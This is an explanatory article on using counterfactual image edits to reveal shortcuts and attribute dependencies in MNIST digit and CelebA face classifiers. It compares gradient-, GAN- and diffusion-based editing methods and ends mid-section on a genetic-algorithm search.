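# Counterfactual image edits for finding shortcuts and attribute dependencies in face and digit classifiers

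## What are shortcuts, and what is a prediction-flipping edit?

An image classifier is a trained model that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "7" for a digit or "smiling" for a face. Most are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers alone which features of a picture led to a prediction. But researchers can change the picture and see whether the prediction changes. A counterfactual edit is a small, realistic change to an image that flips the prediction of the target classifier, the model under investigation. The features that had to change are evidence of what the classifier relies on. If a face must gain lipstick before a network labels it "young", lipstick probably affects how the network estimates age, which the people who trained it may never have suspected.

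### Digits and faces

Handwritten digits and celebrity portraits are often used for such edits, partly because anyone can judge the result by eye. Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023) point out in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* that a person would know to turn a 9 into a 4 by erasing the top.

The digits come from MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel grey images, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. US Census Bureau staff and high-school students wrote them. An earlier release used the staff's digits for training and the students' for testing, and the students' handwriting turned out to be much harder for classifiers. Yadav and Bottou (2019) recount in *Cold Case* that the makers of MNIST wanted training and test sets with similar distributions, so they put both groups of writers into both sets. The best classifiers now get 99.87% of the test digits right,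 and Wagstaff (2025) regards the task as effectively solved in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*. A digit classifier usually outputs ten scores that add up to 1, one for each digit, and the highest score is the prediction. A sloppy 4 might get 0.60 for "4", 0.35 for "9" and a total of 0.05 for the other eight digits.

The faces come from CelebA, a dataset built by MMLAB, a laboratory in Hong Kong. Its official page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, lists 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, with 40 yes/no attributes for each photograph, such as smiling, wearing lipstick, heavy makeup, male, young and pointy nose. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) reports that a professional labelling company supplied the labels. The paper's own system, now old, was right about "male" in 98% of test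 images, "wearing lipstick" in 93%, "smiling" in 92% and "young" in 87%, but about "oval face" in only 66%. The labels range from matters of fact to judgments that are close to matters of taste. A face classifier typically outputs one score between 0 and 1 for each attribute, and a score above 0.5 counts as a yes.

### Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data and that the classifier uses, but that isn't part of what the label means. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network can solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white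 pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network did very well on new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance on images where position no longer matched shape, because it had learned to use position.

The first test could not have revealed this, because all three rules give the same answers on images from the same source as the training set. The same problem occurs outside toy examples. One network that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. According to Geirhos and colleagues, it could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and it combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

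Suppose a test set has 1,000 faces, 500 of them smiling. Of the smiling faces, 450 wear lipstick, while only 50 of the others do. A smile classifier that responds only to lipstick labels 900 of the 1,000 faces correctly. A classifier that responds to the shape of the mouth and mislabels one face in ten also scores 90%. But the lipstick classifier is wrong about every smiling face without lipstick and every unsmiling face with it, and it would do no better than chance in a population where lipstick and smiling were unrelated.

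Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, observe that validation and test data often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, so accuracy stays high in every routine check and problems appear only after deployment. MNIST and CelebA are both prone to this. MNIST's makers mixed the two groups of writers so that the test set would resemble the training set. Liu and colleagues kept the people in CelebA's training and test sets separate, which guards against a network memorising individuals but not against correlations that run through the whole collection. The test images are still professional photographs of celebrities, with whatever links between make-up, sex, age and expression such photographs have.

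Yadav and Bottou found that a rounding error leaves the average MNIST digit half a pixel off centre, and that networks trained on properly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test. Networks score higher on that test if they have adapted to the offset, but it is not a shortcut because it does not help them tell a 3 from an 8.

### Correlation in labels, correlation in predictions, and use

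A classifier has an attribute dependency when its prediction of one attribute relies on another attribute, as when a "smiling" classifier responds to lipstick.

Smiling and lipstick may be correlated in the labels, with faces marked as wearing lipstick more often marked as smiling than other faces. This correlation comes from the photographs and the people who labelled them, and doesn't depend on any classifier.

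The predictions of two classifiers may also be correlated. For example, the scores of a "smiling" classifier and a "lipstick" classifier may rise and fall together over the same photographs. This follows almost automatically from the correlation in the labels, even if both classifiers are flawless and neither uses the other's attribute, with the smile classifier responding only to the curve of the mouth and the lipstick classifier only to lip colour.

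A classifier uses an attribute if changing only that attribute would change the classifier's output. For example, a smile classifier uses lipstick if adding lipstick to a face, with the mouth's shape and everything else unchanged, changes its smile score. Unlike correlation, use has a direction, so a smile classifier may respond to lipstick even if a lipstick classifier doesn't respond to smiles.

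The three can differ in real classifiers. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, compared correlations in the CelebA labels, correlations in the predictions of a set of face classifiers, and how much edits that lowered one classifier's score also changed another's. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in both labels and predictions, but the edits for one barely changed the score for the other. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were weakly correlated in labels and predictions but strongly linked under editing. Someone who had studied only the correlations would have suspected the wrong pair. Conclusions about what a classifier uses still depend on the quality of the edits.

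Not every dependency is a shortcut. Cohen and colleagues also found that "smiling" was linked with "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open", as expected, since a smile lifts the cheeks and often parts the lips. Whether a feature is part of a label's meaning is a human judgement, and people will disagree about labels like "young" or "attractive".

### The edit as an optimisation problem

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, brought counterfactuals into machine learning with people such as loan applicants in mind. Their standard example reads roughly: the bank refused you a loan because your income was £30,000, and with £45,000 you would have got it. The idea comes from philosophy, where a statement about what would have happened is assessed by asking what holds in the closest possible world in which the "if" part is true.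 An explanation of this sort should therefore change as little as possible. The usual way to write the search for such a change is:

x′ = argmin [ L(f(x′), y′) + λR(x′, x) ]

Here x is the original image, as a list of pixel values, and x′ is a candidate for the edited image. The target classifier f gives the output f(x′) for the candidate, and y′ is the output the researcher wants, for instance "smiling". The loss L is large when f(x′) is far from y′ and shrinks as they get closer. R measures how far x′ is from x, and the positive number λ sets how much that distance counts in the total. "Argmin" selects the candidate with the smallest total. If λ is too large, that candidate is nearly identical to the original and the prediction does not flip. A λ that is too small lets the prediction flip, but the edited image may be far from the original, with many unnecessary changes.

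Wachter and colleagues put λ on the other term. They minimised λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where d is the distance, and raised λ step by step until the prediction was close enough to the target. Dividing this expression by λ gives the form above with 1/λ in place of λ, so the two searches are equivalent, but raising λ in one corresponds to lowering it in the other. Comparing settings between papers therefore requires knowing which version each paper uses.

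The choice of R can lead to quite different explanations for the same network and the same person. In one of their examples, a network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They searched for changes that would bring one student's slightly above-average prediction to exactly the average. With plain squared distance, the search set the student's race, coded as 0 or 1, to 0.3, a value no real person could have. When they allowed only 0 or 1, it cut the grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. When they rescaled each variable by its usual spread, the grade average stayed at about 3.0 and the exam score dropped from 39 to 34.

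### Why the search needs a generator

Both problems get much worse with images. Minimising the objective over raw pixels tends to produce adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, so that the prediction changes without any meaningful change in content.

A simplified classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, shows why. If every pixel shifts by a tiny amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the score rises by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). That sum grows as pixels are added, while each pixel still changes by at most ε. The face classifiers that Cohen and colleagues examined take colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, so ε can be far too small to see. Painting a smile onto the face would change fewer pixels by much larger amounts. Squared pixel distance is large for big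 changes and very small for thousands of minute ones, so penalising it steers the search towards the invisible pattern.

Real networks are not weighted sums, and researchers disagree about why they are so easy to fool. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, reviews the main explanations. Some are based on the nearly linear behaviour of networks, and others on unusual regions of image space where training data are absent or the decision boundary lies at a bad angle. Another is that the invisible patterns are real regularities in the training data that help with prediction but that people can't see. If so, an adversarial example is good evidence of what the classifier uses, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the classifier uses lipstick.

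One formula yields both counterfactual edits and adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally equivalent and differ in the meaning of what changes. Freiesleben instead proposes formal criteria, chiefly that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be. His digit examples fit this criterion well. An edit to the lower-left stroke turns a 6 into a 5, while scattered dots around a 0 make a network output "5" although the digit is plainly still a 0. Shortcut edits fit it less well. If adding lipstick to an unsmiling face switches a "smiling" classifier to yes, the new prediction is wrong, so the image is adversarial by the misclassification test. Yet this is exactly the edit that an investigator of shortcuts hopes to find. Browne and Swift's criterion suits this purpose better because it counts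 a change as an explanation when a person can see and name it.

Wachter and colleagues had already noted that adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the "space of real-images", and that a counterfactual must come from a possible world as well as a close one. That space is called the data manifold, the set of realistic images within the much larger set of all possible pixel arrays. Even MNIST's small format allows about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ arrays (256 grey levels at each of 784 pixels), nearly all of which look like static. Realistic digits are a tiny fraction of these, but one can gradually slant a 7 or close the top of a 4 without the image turning into static along the way.

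A generator is a model trained on many examples to produce similar images. It makes each image from a code, a list of numbers far shorter than the list of pixels, and the space of all such codes is its latent space. Nearby codes generally give similar pictures, so a small step may thicken a stroke or widen a smile. Researchers first find a code z from which the generator G closely reproduces the original image, then adjust z until the classifier's output for G(z) flips. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) states that any generative model will work if its latent space is small and it can encode and alter images accurately. Invisible speckle is hard to produce this way because a generator trained to draw faces has little ability to draw it. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) gives the same reason for using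 diffusion models, a recent family of generators, noting that following the classifier's gradient alone runs a high risk of adversarial changes.

The safeguard is partial. Altmeyer and colleagues turned a 9 into a convincing 4 with a good generator, but the same search failed with a weak one. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) stresses that adversarial examples also exist on the data manifold, and that a search with a powerful generator can find them when the distance measure matches human perception poorly. The range of images a generator can produce also differs from the range of realistic images. A generator trained on celebrity portraits learns their correlations, so it may add lipstick along with a smile whether or not lipstick affects the classifier's output.

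### What an edit is evidence of

Heatmaps, the main alternative to edits, mark the regions of an image that mattered for a prediction. A heatmap would be of little use for separating smiling from lipstick, since both are at the mouth. A bright patch over the lips could mean that the classifier responds to their curve, their colour, or the teeth between them. An edit shows whether the corners of the mouth go up or the lips turn red. Zaher and colleagues describe the same advantage, that a counterfactual specifies which features should change and how.

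The edit explains the classifier. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual describes what a belief depends on, and that the belief may be unfounded. In their example, someone trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn. The trust would vanish if the person had a different star sign, even though star signs have no bearing on honesty. Similarly, if adding lipstick flips a prediction from "old" to "young", that is not evidence that lipstick makes people younger, or even that younger people wear more of it.

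If the smallest change that flips a prediction includes a change of race, then the prediction for that individual depended on race. If it doesn't, race may still have mattered, because there are usually several ways to flip a prediction and the search returned only one. In the law-school example, counterfactuals for the same network changed the race of black students but not of white students.

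## How is an image edited until the prediction flips?

Most methods find an edit by following the target classifier's gradient. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each entry in the image's code, and each number is how fast the classifier's score rises as that entry increases. Anyone with a copy of the classifier can compute the gradient quickly, because training relies on the same calculation. The methods differ in how often they compute the gradient, what they apply it to, and which generator turns the result into a picture.

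### Gradient ascent on the code

The simplest procedure is one that Goldwasser and Hooker propose in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* and call Counterfactual Attacks. It repeats the small steps of a standard recipe for adversarial examples, but changes the code instead of the pixels. To raise a score f(x) to a target y′:

1. Encode the image x as a code z for the generator G.
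2. Compute the score f(G(z)). If it has reached y′, go to step 4.
3. Replace z with z + η∇f(G(z)), where ∇f(G(z)) is the gradient and η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Return to step 2.
4. Decode the final z. The image G(z) is the edit.

To lower a score, one subtracts the gradient instead of adding it. For digits, f is the score of whichever digit the researcher wants.

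Step 1 is easy with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn together to compress an image into a code and rebuild it. Goldwasser and Hooker used one for MNIST, with codes of 64 numbers for images of 784 pixels. For CelebA they used StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones while a generator learns to make them harder to distinguish. StyleGAN3 has no encoder, so they had to search for the code that best reproduced each photograph. This did not always work, and in three of their examples the reconstruction altered the person's profile, eyes or hair before any editing began.

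Reconstructing an image can also shift its score before any editing begins. One handwritten 6 scored 0.15 for "6" and 0.82 for "0". Its reconstruction scored 0.27 for "6", and the edit raised this to 0.45 after 250 search steps, 0.65 after 500 and 0.70 after 1,000. About a fifth of the total rise therefore came from the reconstruction.

The procedure omits the distance penalty λR from the usual objective. Goldwasser and Hooker see no reasonable rule for choosing λ with images, so they instead start from the original image's code and stop when the score reaches the target. This favours small edits but does not enforce them. They suggest limiting the number of steps, partly to discard edits that have changed the image beyond recognition. For faces, they set the target at 0.75 if the original scored below 0.5 and at 0.25 otherwise, so their edits end well past the point where the prediction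 flips.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose that a face can vary in only two ways, smile s and make-up m, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An invented "smiling" classifier computes a raw number called the logit,

logit = 2s + 1.5m − 2,

and converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, so the prediction flips there. The term 1.5m means that this classifier uses make-up as a shortcut.

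A face with s = 0.3 and m = 0.4 has a logit of 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 = −0.8 and a score of 0.31, so the classifier labels it "not smiling". The logit has to rise by 0.8 to flip the prediction. More smile alone would do it, if s rose by 0.4, and so would more make-up alone, if m rose by 0.53. The shortest step changes both, in the direction of the weights (2, 1.5):

0.8 / (2² + 1.5²) × (2, 1.5) = 0.128 × (2, 1.5) = (0.256, 0.192)

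The edited face has s = 0.556 and m = 0.592, and its logit is exactly 0. The step has length 0.32, compared with 0.4 when only the smile changes. It adds smile and make-up in the ratio 4 to 3, the ratio of their weights. A person who did not know the formula would see make-up appear on a face that only needed to smile and have reason to suspect the shortcut.

Gradient ascent reaches the same point without solving an equation. The gradient of the score f is f(1 − f) × (2, 1.5), which always points in the same direction. With η = 0.1, the score climbs from 0.31 through 0.34, 0.37, 0.41, 0.44 and 0.48 to 0.52, and the prediction flips on the sixth step. If the target were 0.75 instead of 0.5, the search would continue to about s = 0.91 and m = 0.86, and both changes would be more than twice as large, so a large edit may only reflect a high target.

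The proportions depend on the generator too. Suppose another generator has a code with two entries, a and b, where s = a but m = 2b, so make-up changes by twice as much as b. In terms of this code, the same classifier's logit is 2a + 3b − 2. The shortest step in the code is 0.8/13 × (2, 3) = (0.123, 0.185), which adds 0.123 of smile and 0.369 of make-up. The edit adds three times as much make-up as smile, although the classifier has not changed. In a real generator, every gradient in latent space likewise combines how strongly the classifier responds to pixels with how strongly the pixels respond to the code. Make-up in an edit can point to a dependency, but the amount of make-up does not measure the dependency's strength unless the comparison keeps the generator fixed.

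### One gradient and a search for the step size

Cohen and colleagues use an earlier method called Latent Shift, which computes the gradient only once. Starting from the code z₀ of the original image, it moves along a straight line:

z_λ = z₀ − λ ∇f(G(z₀))

Here λ is a step size, not the distance weight λ in the usual objective. The minus sign lowers the score, because the researchers start from faces that a classifier labels "yes". They increase λ in steps until the score has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. They chose 0.6 because edits that barely crossed 0.5 were not always large enough to make a reasonable counterfactual.

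With the sign reversed, Latent Shift gives the same edit as gradient ascent in the worked example. The gradient's direction is the same everywhere, so a single move with λ ≈ 0.6 takes the face to the boundary. In a real network the direction changes along the way, and continuing in a straight line may stop lowering the score. The second stopping rule ends the search when the score starts to rise again, which can happen before the prediction flips. A fall of 0.6 always flips the prediction, because no score exceeds 1 and such a fall leaves it at 0.4 or less. A face that starts at 0.55 cannot fall that far, so its search stops only if the score starts to rise again, which may happen before or after the score passes 0.5.

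Cohen and colleagues combined a pretrained face autoencoder with pretrained classifiers. The method only requires that both networks have gradients and handle the same kind of image, so one autoencoder can serve as a common reference for all the classifiers. Each edit takes a few seconds on a single graphics processor, most of it spent searching for λ. They compare the edited image with the reconstruction G(z₀), not the original photograph, which removes the kind of error that raised the handwritten 6 from 0.15 to 0.27.

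### A generator trained for one classifier

Latent Shift and Counterfactual Attacks run a new search for every image. In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) instead trained a generator to produce the edits. They divided the range of the target classifier's score into equal bins, for example ten bins of width 0.1. Their generator is a conditional GAN, which takes an extra input along with the image's code, in this case a bin number. Its output should be the same face with a score in that bin. Going through the bins in order produces a series of pictures in which, for example, a smile gradually appears and widens.

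The training objective combines three requirements:

- **Realism.** The discriminator should be unable to tell the edited images from real photographs.
- **Agreement with the classifier.** If the request is to raise the score by δ, the edited image should score f(x) + δ. A penalty grows with the mismatch between the requested score and the actual one.
- **Reversibility.** Requesting the original bin should return the original image, whether the generator starts from the original or from an edited version.

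The third requirement keeps the person recognisable. Singla and colleagues gave it 100 times the weight of the others and tested the effect of changing the weights for a "young" classifier. With the full objective, a face-recognition network matched 72.2% of the edited faces to the original person. Without the reversibility terms, it matched none. Without the realism term, it matched 99.8%, but the images looked less like photographs, as measured by a rise in Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 53.4 to 67.2. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images after a standard network has processed them, and a lower score is better.

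People could usually see what the edits changed. Singla and colleagues showed crowd workers series of edited faces and asked whether age, smile, hairstyle or beard was changing. The majority answer was right for 99% of the smile series but only 50% of the fringe series, where the changes were subtle.

After training, an edit requires only one pass through the network. However, the generator is specific to one classifier, so a researcher who wants to study another must train a new generator. The edits may also include changes that don't affect the classifier's score, because the discriminator compares the generated images for a bin with real photographs whose scores fall in that bin. If the photographs with high "smiling" scores happen to show more lipstick, adding lipstick makes a generated image harder to distinguish from a real one, whether or not lipstick raises the score. Cohen and colleagues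 object to conditional generators in general on similar grounds, since such a generator learns from the data and may not capture the exact features that a classifier uses. The objection applies only partly to Singla and colleagues' method, because its agreement penalty passes through the classifier.

### Noising and denoising a photograph

Diffusion models have largely displaced GANs in this work. During training, random noise gradually covers each image, and a network learns to reverse the process one level at a time. The noisy image at level t is

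z_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε,

where ε is random noise and a_t shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the level rises. A network that starts from pure noise and works down through the levels produces a new face. To edit an existing face, one adds only some noise, enough to erase details but not the overall structure, and steers the denoising towards the other prediction.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced this approach under the name DiME. They used 200 noise levels and added noise up to level 60. At each level on the way back, they nudged the image in the direction that reduces a loss:

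loss = λc · (classification loss) + λp · (perceptual loss)

The classification loss is the term L in the usual objective. The perceptual loss replaces the distance R and compares another network's internal activations for the edited and original images. Jeanneret and colleagues also added a small penalty on pixel differences.

The target classifier has learned only from clean images, so its output for a noisy one may be meaningless. Earlier work on steering diffusion models used classifiers trained on noisy images, but doing that here would explain a different classifier from the one under investigation. DiME therefore fully denoises a copy of the image at every noise level, applies the classifier to the clean copy, and computes the gradient there. An exact calculation would trace the gradient back through every denoising step, which takes too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues instead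 divide the gradient by √a_t, an approximation that follows from the noising formula.

DiME is slow because it denoises repeatedly. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), which introduced a faster variant called FastDiME, reports that DiME runs a whole diffusion process for each step. One edit goes through 60 noise levels, with up to 59 further denoising steps at each, for a total of roughly 1,800 steps. If the prediction does not flip, the process starts again with a larger λc. Jeanneret and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 15, and counted the image as a failure if none flipped the prediction.

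DiME's edits were much better than those of the earlier generators. For "smiling", DiME reached an FID of 3.17, compared with 35.8 for progressive exaggeration. The face-recognition network matched 98.3% of DiME's edited faces to the original person, compared with 85.3% for progressive exaggeration. Some of the gain in FID may come from leaving more of each photograph untouched, a problem the same researchers raised a year later.

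### From an adversarial change to a visible one

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, took a different route with a method called ACE. They returned to the search over raw pixels that normally yields adversarial examples, and placed a diffusion model between the image and the classifier. The first stage minimises the usual objective with one change:

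x′ = argmin [ L(f(F(x′)), y′) + λR(x′, x) ]

The classifier f is unchanged, but it receives F(x′) instead of x′, where F is a filter that adds a little noise and then removes it. The filter also removes invisible patterns of tiny pixel changes, so they cannot reduce the loss. The search can therefore succeed only by making broader changes that the filter preserves, such as lifting a corner of the mouth.

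The filter may also make unintended changes, such as altering a person's hair while the search is changing the smile. The second stage marks the areas where the result differs most from the original and redraws only those, restoring the original everywhere else. The picture of the marked areas also shows where to look for the change.

ACE adds only 5 of 50 levels of noise and searches for 50 steps. An edit takes about 500 denoising steps in total, which makes ACE 3.6 times faster than DiME. Measuring the distance between the original and edited images by adding up absolute pixel differences gives small, local edits, while using squared differences gives broader ones, so two researchers could get different-looking explanations of the same classifier.

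Jeanneret and colleagues also pointed out a flaw in the usual FID comparison. Most pixels in an edited face are identical to the original's, so a method can score well by changing little. They proposed comparing edited images from one part of the dataset with the original photographs from the other part. For "smiling", ACE scored 1.27 and DiME 3.17 on the ordinary FID, but 3.97 and 4.89 on the corrected version, which roughly halved the gap.

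### What the 2026 methods improve

Recent methods keep the main ideas of DiME and ACE but make the edits faster and more local. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, replace DiME's repeated denoising with a single estimate. The diffusion network predicts the noise ε in the current image, and rearranging the noising formula gives the clean image directly:

x ≈ (z_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε) / √a_t

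This estimate is crude. Used alone, it flipped only 55.2% of "smiling" predictions and gave a poor FID of 95.76. Making the guidance eight times stronger flipped all of them, but the FID was still 15.94 and the faces had visible flaws. The remaining improvement came from masks. At each level, MaskDiME allows changes only where the classifier's gradient is largest, in the top 5% of pixels for a smile and the top 10% for age, plus a narrow margin. A second, tighter mask controls which changes carry over to the clean image. With both masks, MaskDiME flipped every prediction in the CelebA tests, reached an FID of 0.71 and ran more than 30 times faster than DiME. The corrected FID was 3.29, against DiME's 4.89, so the gain in realism is smaller than the FID of 0.71 suggests.

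Masks can cause an edit to miss a shortcut. A mask covering five per cent of a 128 × 128 image contains about 820 pixels. If a smile classifier responds strongly to the mouth and weakly to the whole hairstyle, the mask will probably cover the mouth, and the edit will leave the hair unchanged.

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) works at one fixed noise level instead of moving through the noise levels. It mixes 60% of the image with 40% noise, then adjusts this noisy image up to 15 times. After each adjustment, a specially trained network predicts the clean image in one step. Editing stops once the classifier gives the wanted label a score of at least 0.85, and the adjustments become gentler as the score gets close. A mask records every area that earlier steps have changed, so that a half-finished smile does not disappear when the gradient moves elsewhere.

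FiRe makes 1,000 edits in 6.37 minutes, around three times faster than MaskDiME and with an eighth of the computation. But it needs a new generator for each dataset, and training the one for CelebA took 20.4 hours on four processors. FiRe saves roughly 13 minutes per 1,000 edits, so a researcher who already has a diffusion model would need to make nearly 100,000 edits to make up for the training time.

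The FID for smiles is 0.69, almost the same as MaskDiME's, but the edits change fewer other attributes. Zeng and colleagues used an attribute scorer, a separate model that estimates which attributes differ between the original and edited faces. They counted an average of 1.71 changed attributes per smile edit, against 2.78 for MaskDiME. Early stopping contributes to the lower count. In a test on higher-resolution faces, switching it off raised the count from 1.22 to 1.42 without flipping any more predictions.

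However, a lower count is not always better. In the worked example, the shortest edit changes make-up as well as the smile because the classifier uses both. A method that changed only the smile would have a lower count but would not show that the classifier uses make-up as a shortcut.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) introduces C-VCE, a method that gives the user more direct control. A layer inside its diffusion network represents named attributes such as "smiling" and "young". The user switches an attribute on or off, and the network denoises the image accordingly. The method uses a classifier's gradient only to choose which areas may change, and it pulls the rest of the image back towards the original. C-VCE changed pixels by 31% less on average than L-DVCE, an earlier diffusion method that follows classifier gradients.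 A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's images, compared with 3.8% of L-DVCE's. C-VCE flipped slightly fewer predictions than L-DVCE, 97.9% against 99.8%.

The attribute layer makes the edits easier to describe but weakens them as evidence about the classifier. The classifier's gradient determines what changes in the other diffusion methods, but in C-VCE it determines only where the image changes. The labelled training photographs determine what an attribute such as a smile looks like.

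### How the methods compare

| Method | Use of the classifier's gradient | Cost of an edit | Is the generator independent of the classifier? | Does the prediction always flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Attacks | At every step | Up to 1,000 steps in the digit example | Yes | Yes, if the search reaches its target |
| Latent Shift | Once per image | A few seconds | Yes | No |
| Progressive exaggeration | During training only | One pass, after training for each classifier | No | No |
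| DiME | At every noise level | About 1,800 denoising steps | Yes | No |
| ACE | At every search step | About 500 denoising steps | Yes | No |
| MaskDiME | At every noise level | Less than a thirtieth of DiME's time | Yes | In all CelebA tests, but without a guarantee |
| FiRe | At every adjustment | About 0.4 seconds | Yes, but each dataset needs its own | In all CelebA tests, but without a guarantee |
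| C-VCE | Only to choose where to edit | Up to 200 denoising steps | Yes, but it learns from attribute labels | No |

Every method in the table needs the classifier's gradient at some stage, so none works unmodified on a commercial service that returns only a label or a score. Cohen and colleagues mention one alternative, training a separate model to predict which change in the code will alter the classifier's output. This works without gradients, but the separate model's errors could affect the edit.

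For finding shortcuts, a generator that is independent of the classifier is probably more useful than a fast one. Suppose two "smiling" classifiers share one generator, and their edits start from the same photographs and use the same settings. If only the first classifier's edits add lipstick, the generator's biases cannot explain the difference, so it must come from the classifiers. If each classifier had its own generator, the difference could come from the generators or the classifiers.

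Only Counterfactual Attacks makes the flip part of its stopping rule, but its search can still fail. It can get stuck at a point where every small change to the code lowers the score, and if the number of steps is limited, it then ends without an edit. Goldwasser and Hooker are right that methods that only balance several losses do not guarantee the wanted score, but their own method guarantees it only for the images on which the search succeeds.

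Success rates are also hard to compare across papers. The ACE paper reports that at least 95% of its edits flipped the prediction, including 99.35% for age with the squared-distance version. The comparison table in *MaskDiME*, which draws on several earlier papers, lists 77.5% for the same version. Given such discrepancies, a difference of two or three points between methods means little unless the same team ran both. Failed edits can also distort the other measurements. Jeanneret and colleagues followed the usual practice of calculating the realism and similarity of DiME's edits from the successful ones only, so a method that fails on difficult faces can look better than one that succeeds on them.

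A failed edit is weak evidence about whether the classifier uses the attribute. Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, a combination that hardly occurs in CelebA. L-DVCE flipped the classifier's "beard" prediction in 74.8% of cases, often by pasting on unconvincing facial hair, while C-VCE succeeded in only 1.3%. They regard C-VCE's result as a strength, because its images stay close to the training data. But a researcher who had only C-VCE's edits might conclude that the classifier could not detect a beard on a woman, when the generator had almost never produced one.

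## What do the edits show about digit classifiers?

Goldwasser and Hooker used MNIST as a simple first test of their method. Their classifier was a small network with two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and two ordinary layers. They stopped training after one pass through the data so that the classifier would still make enough mistakes to study. It labelled 97% of the 10,000 test images correctly, which left about 300 errors. Their generator was a variational autoencoder, which is trained to have a smooth latent space. They penalised generated images that had too much ink or rough edges.

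### Repairing a misread digit

The network had misread one handwritten 6 as a 0. Reconstruction alone raised the digit's score for "6" from 0.15 to 0.27. The search then raised it by another 0.43, and as the score rose, the stroke at the top left of the digit grew longer.

Most of that gain came in the first 500 steps, when the score rose by 0.38, compared with 0.05 in the last 500. Between steps 250 and 500 the score passed 0.5, above which no other digit can score higher. The second half of the search therefore altered a digit that the network already labelled correctly.

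Goldwasser and Hooker repaired eight more errors, stopping each search when the correct digit scored 0.5. By their account, the network mistook a 7 for a 1 because its tip dipped down, a 0 for an 8 because its top circled over, and an 8 for a 1 because its base did not join up. A person might notice the same flaws in the handwriting, but these explanations describe only what changed in each picture. They did not change only the tip of the 7 and run the network again, and a generator that tends to produce smooth edges may have smoothed other parts of the digit too.

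### Where one digit ends and another begins

Edits of correctly labelled digits show where a classifier's decision boundaries lie, meaning the sets of images at which two labels tie for the highest score. In Goldwasser and Hooker's examples, a 4 became a 9 when its left prong curled and lengthened, and a 0 became an 8 when its middle narrowed and a connecting bar appeared. A person would draw these boundaries in much the same places.

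An edited digit can pass through another class before it reaches its target. In *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019) edited 9s for a classifier with 99.10% test accuracy, using a GAN with a code of only ten numbers. When the target was 2 or 6, the 9 first turned into a 0 and then into the target. The search follows the slope of its objective, so making the 9 more like a 0 must at first have helped raise the score for "6". This suggests that the classifier's region for 0 lies between its regions for 9 and 6 along the paths the generator can produce.

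Liu and colleagues took such paths as evidence about both the space of digit images and which digits the classifier treats as similar, but their experiment cannot separate the two. Because the generator's code had ten numbers, it may have allowed no other smooth path from a 9 to a 6. Repeating the search with the same generator and a different classifier would help distinguish the generator's influence from the classifier's. Liu and colleagues also ran the search in the opposite direction, increasing the classifier's confidence in its original label, and the digits took on a more regular handwriting style.

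The edit to a single digit may reflect a quirk of one person's handwriting. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) instead averages the change at each pixel over many digits, which shows where 0s typically lose and gain ink when they are edited into 6s. But averaging can also hide a change, because a stroke that moves left in half the images and right in the other half partly cancels out.

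### Broken digits

Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*, found a less sensible boundary in a digit classifier with 96% accuracy. They searched for edits with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 100 candidates and repeatedly varies and recombines the best. It favours edits that change the prediction a lot, change the input little and are rated plausible by a GAN's discriminator. The search needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradient.

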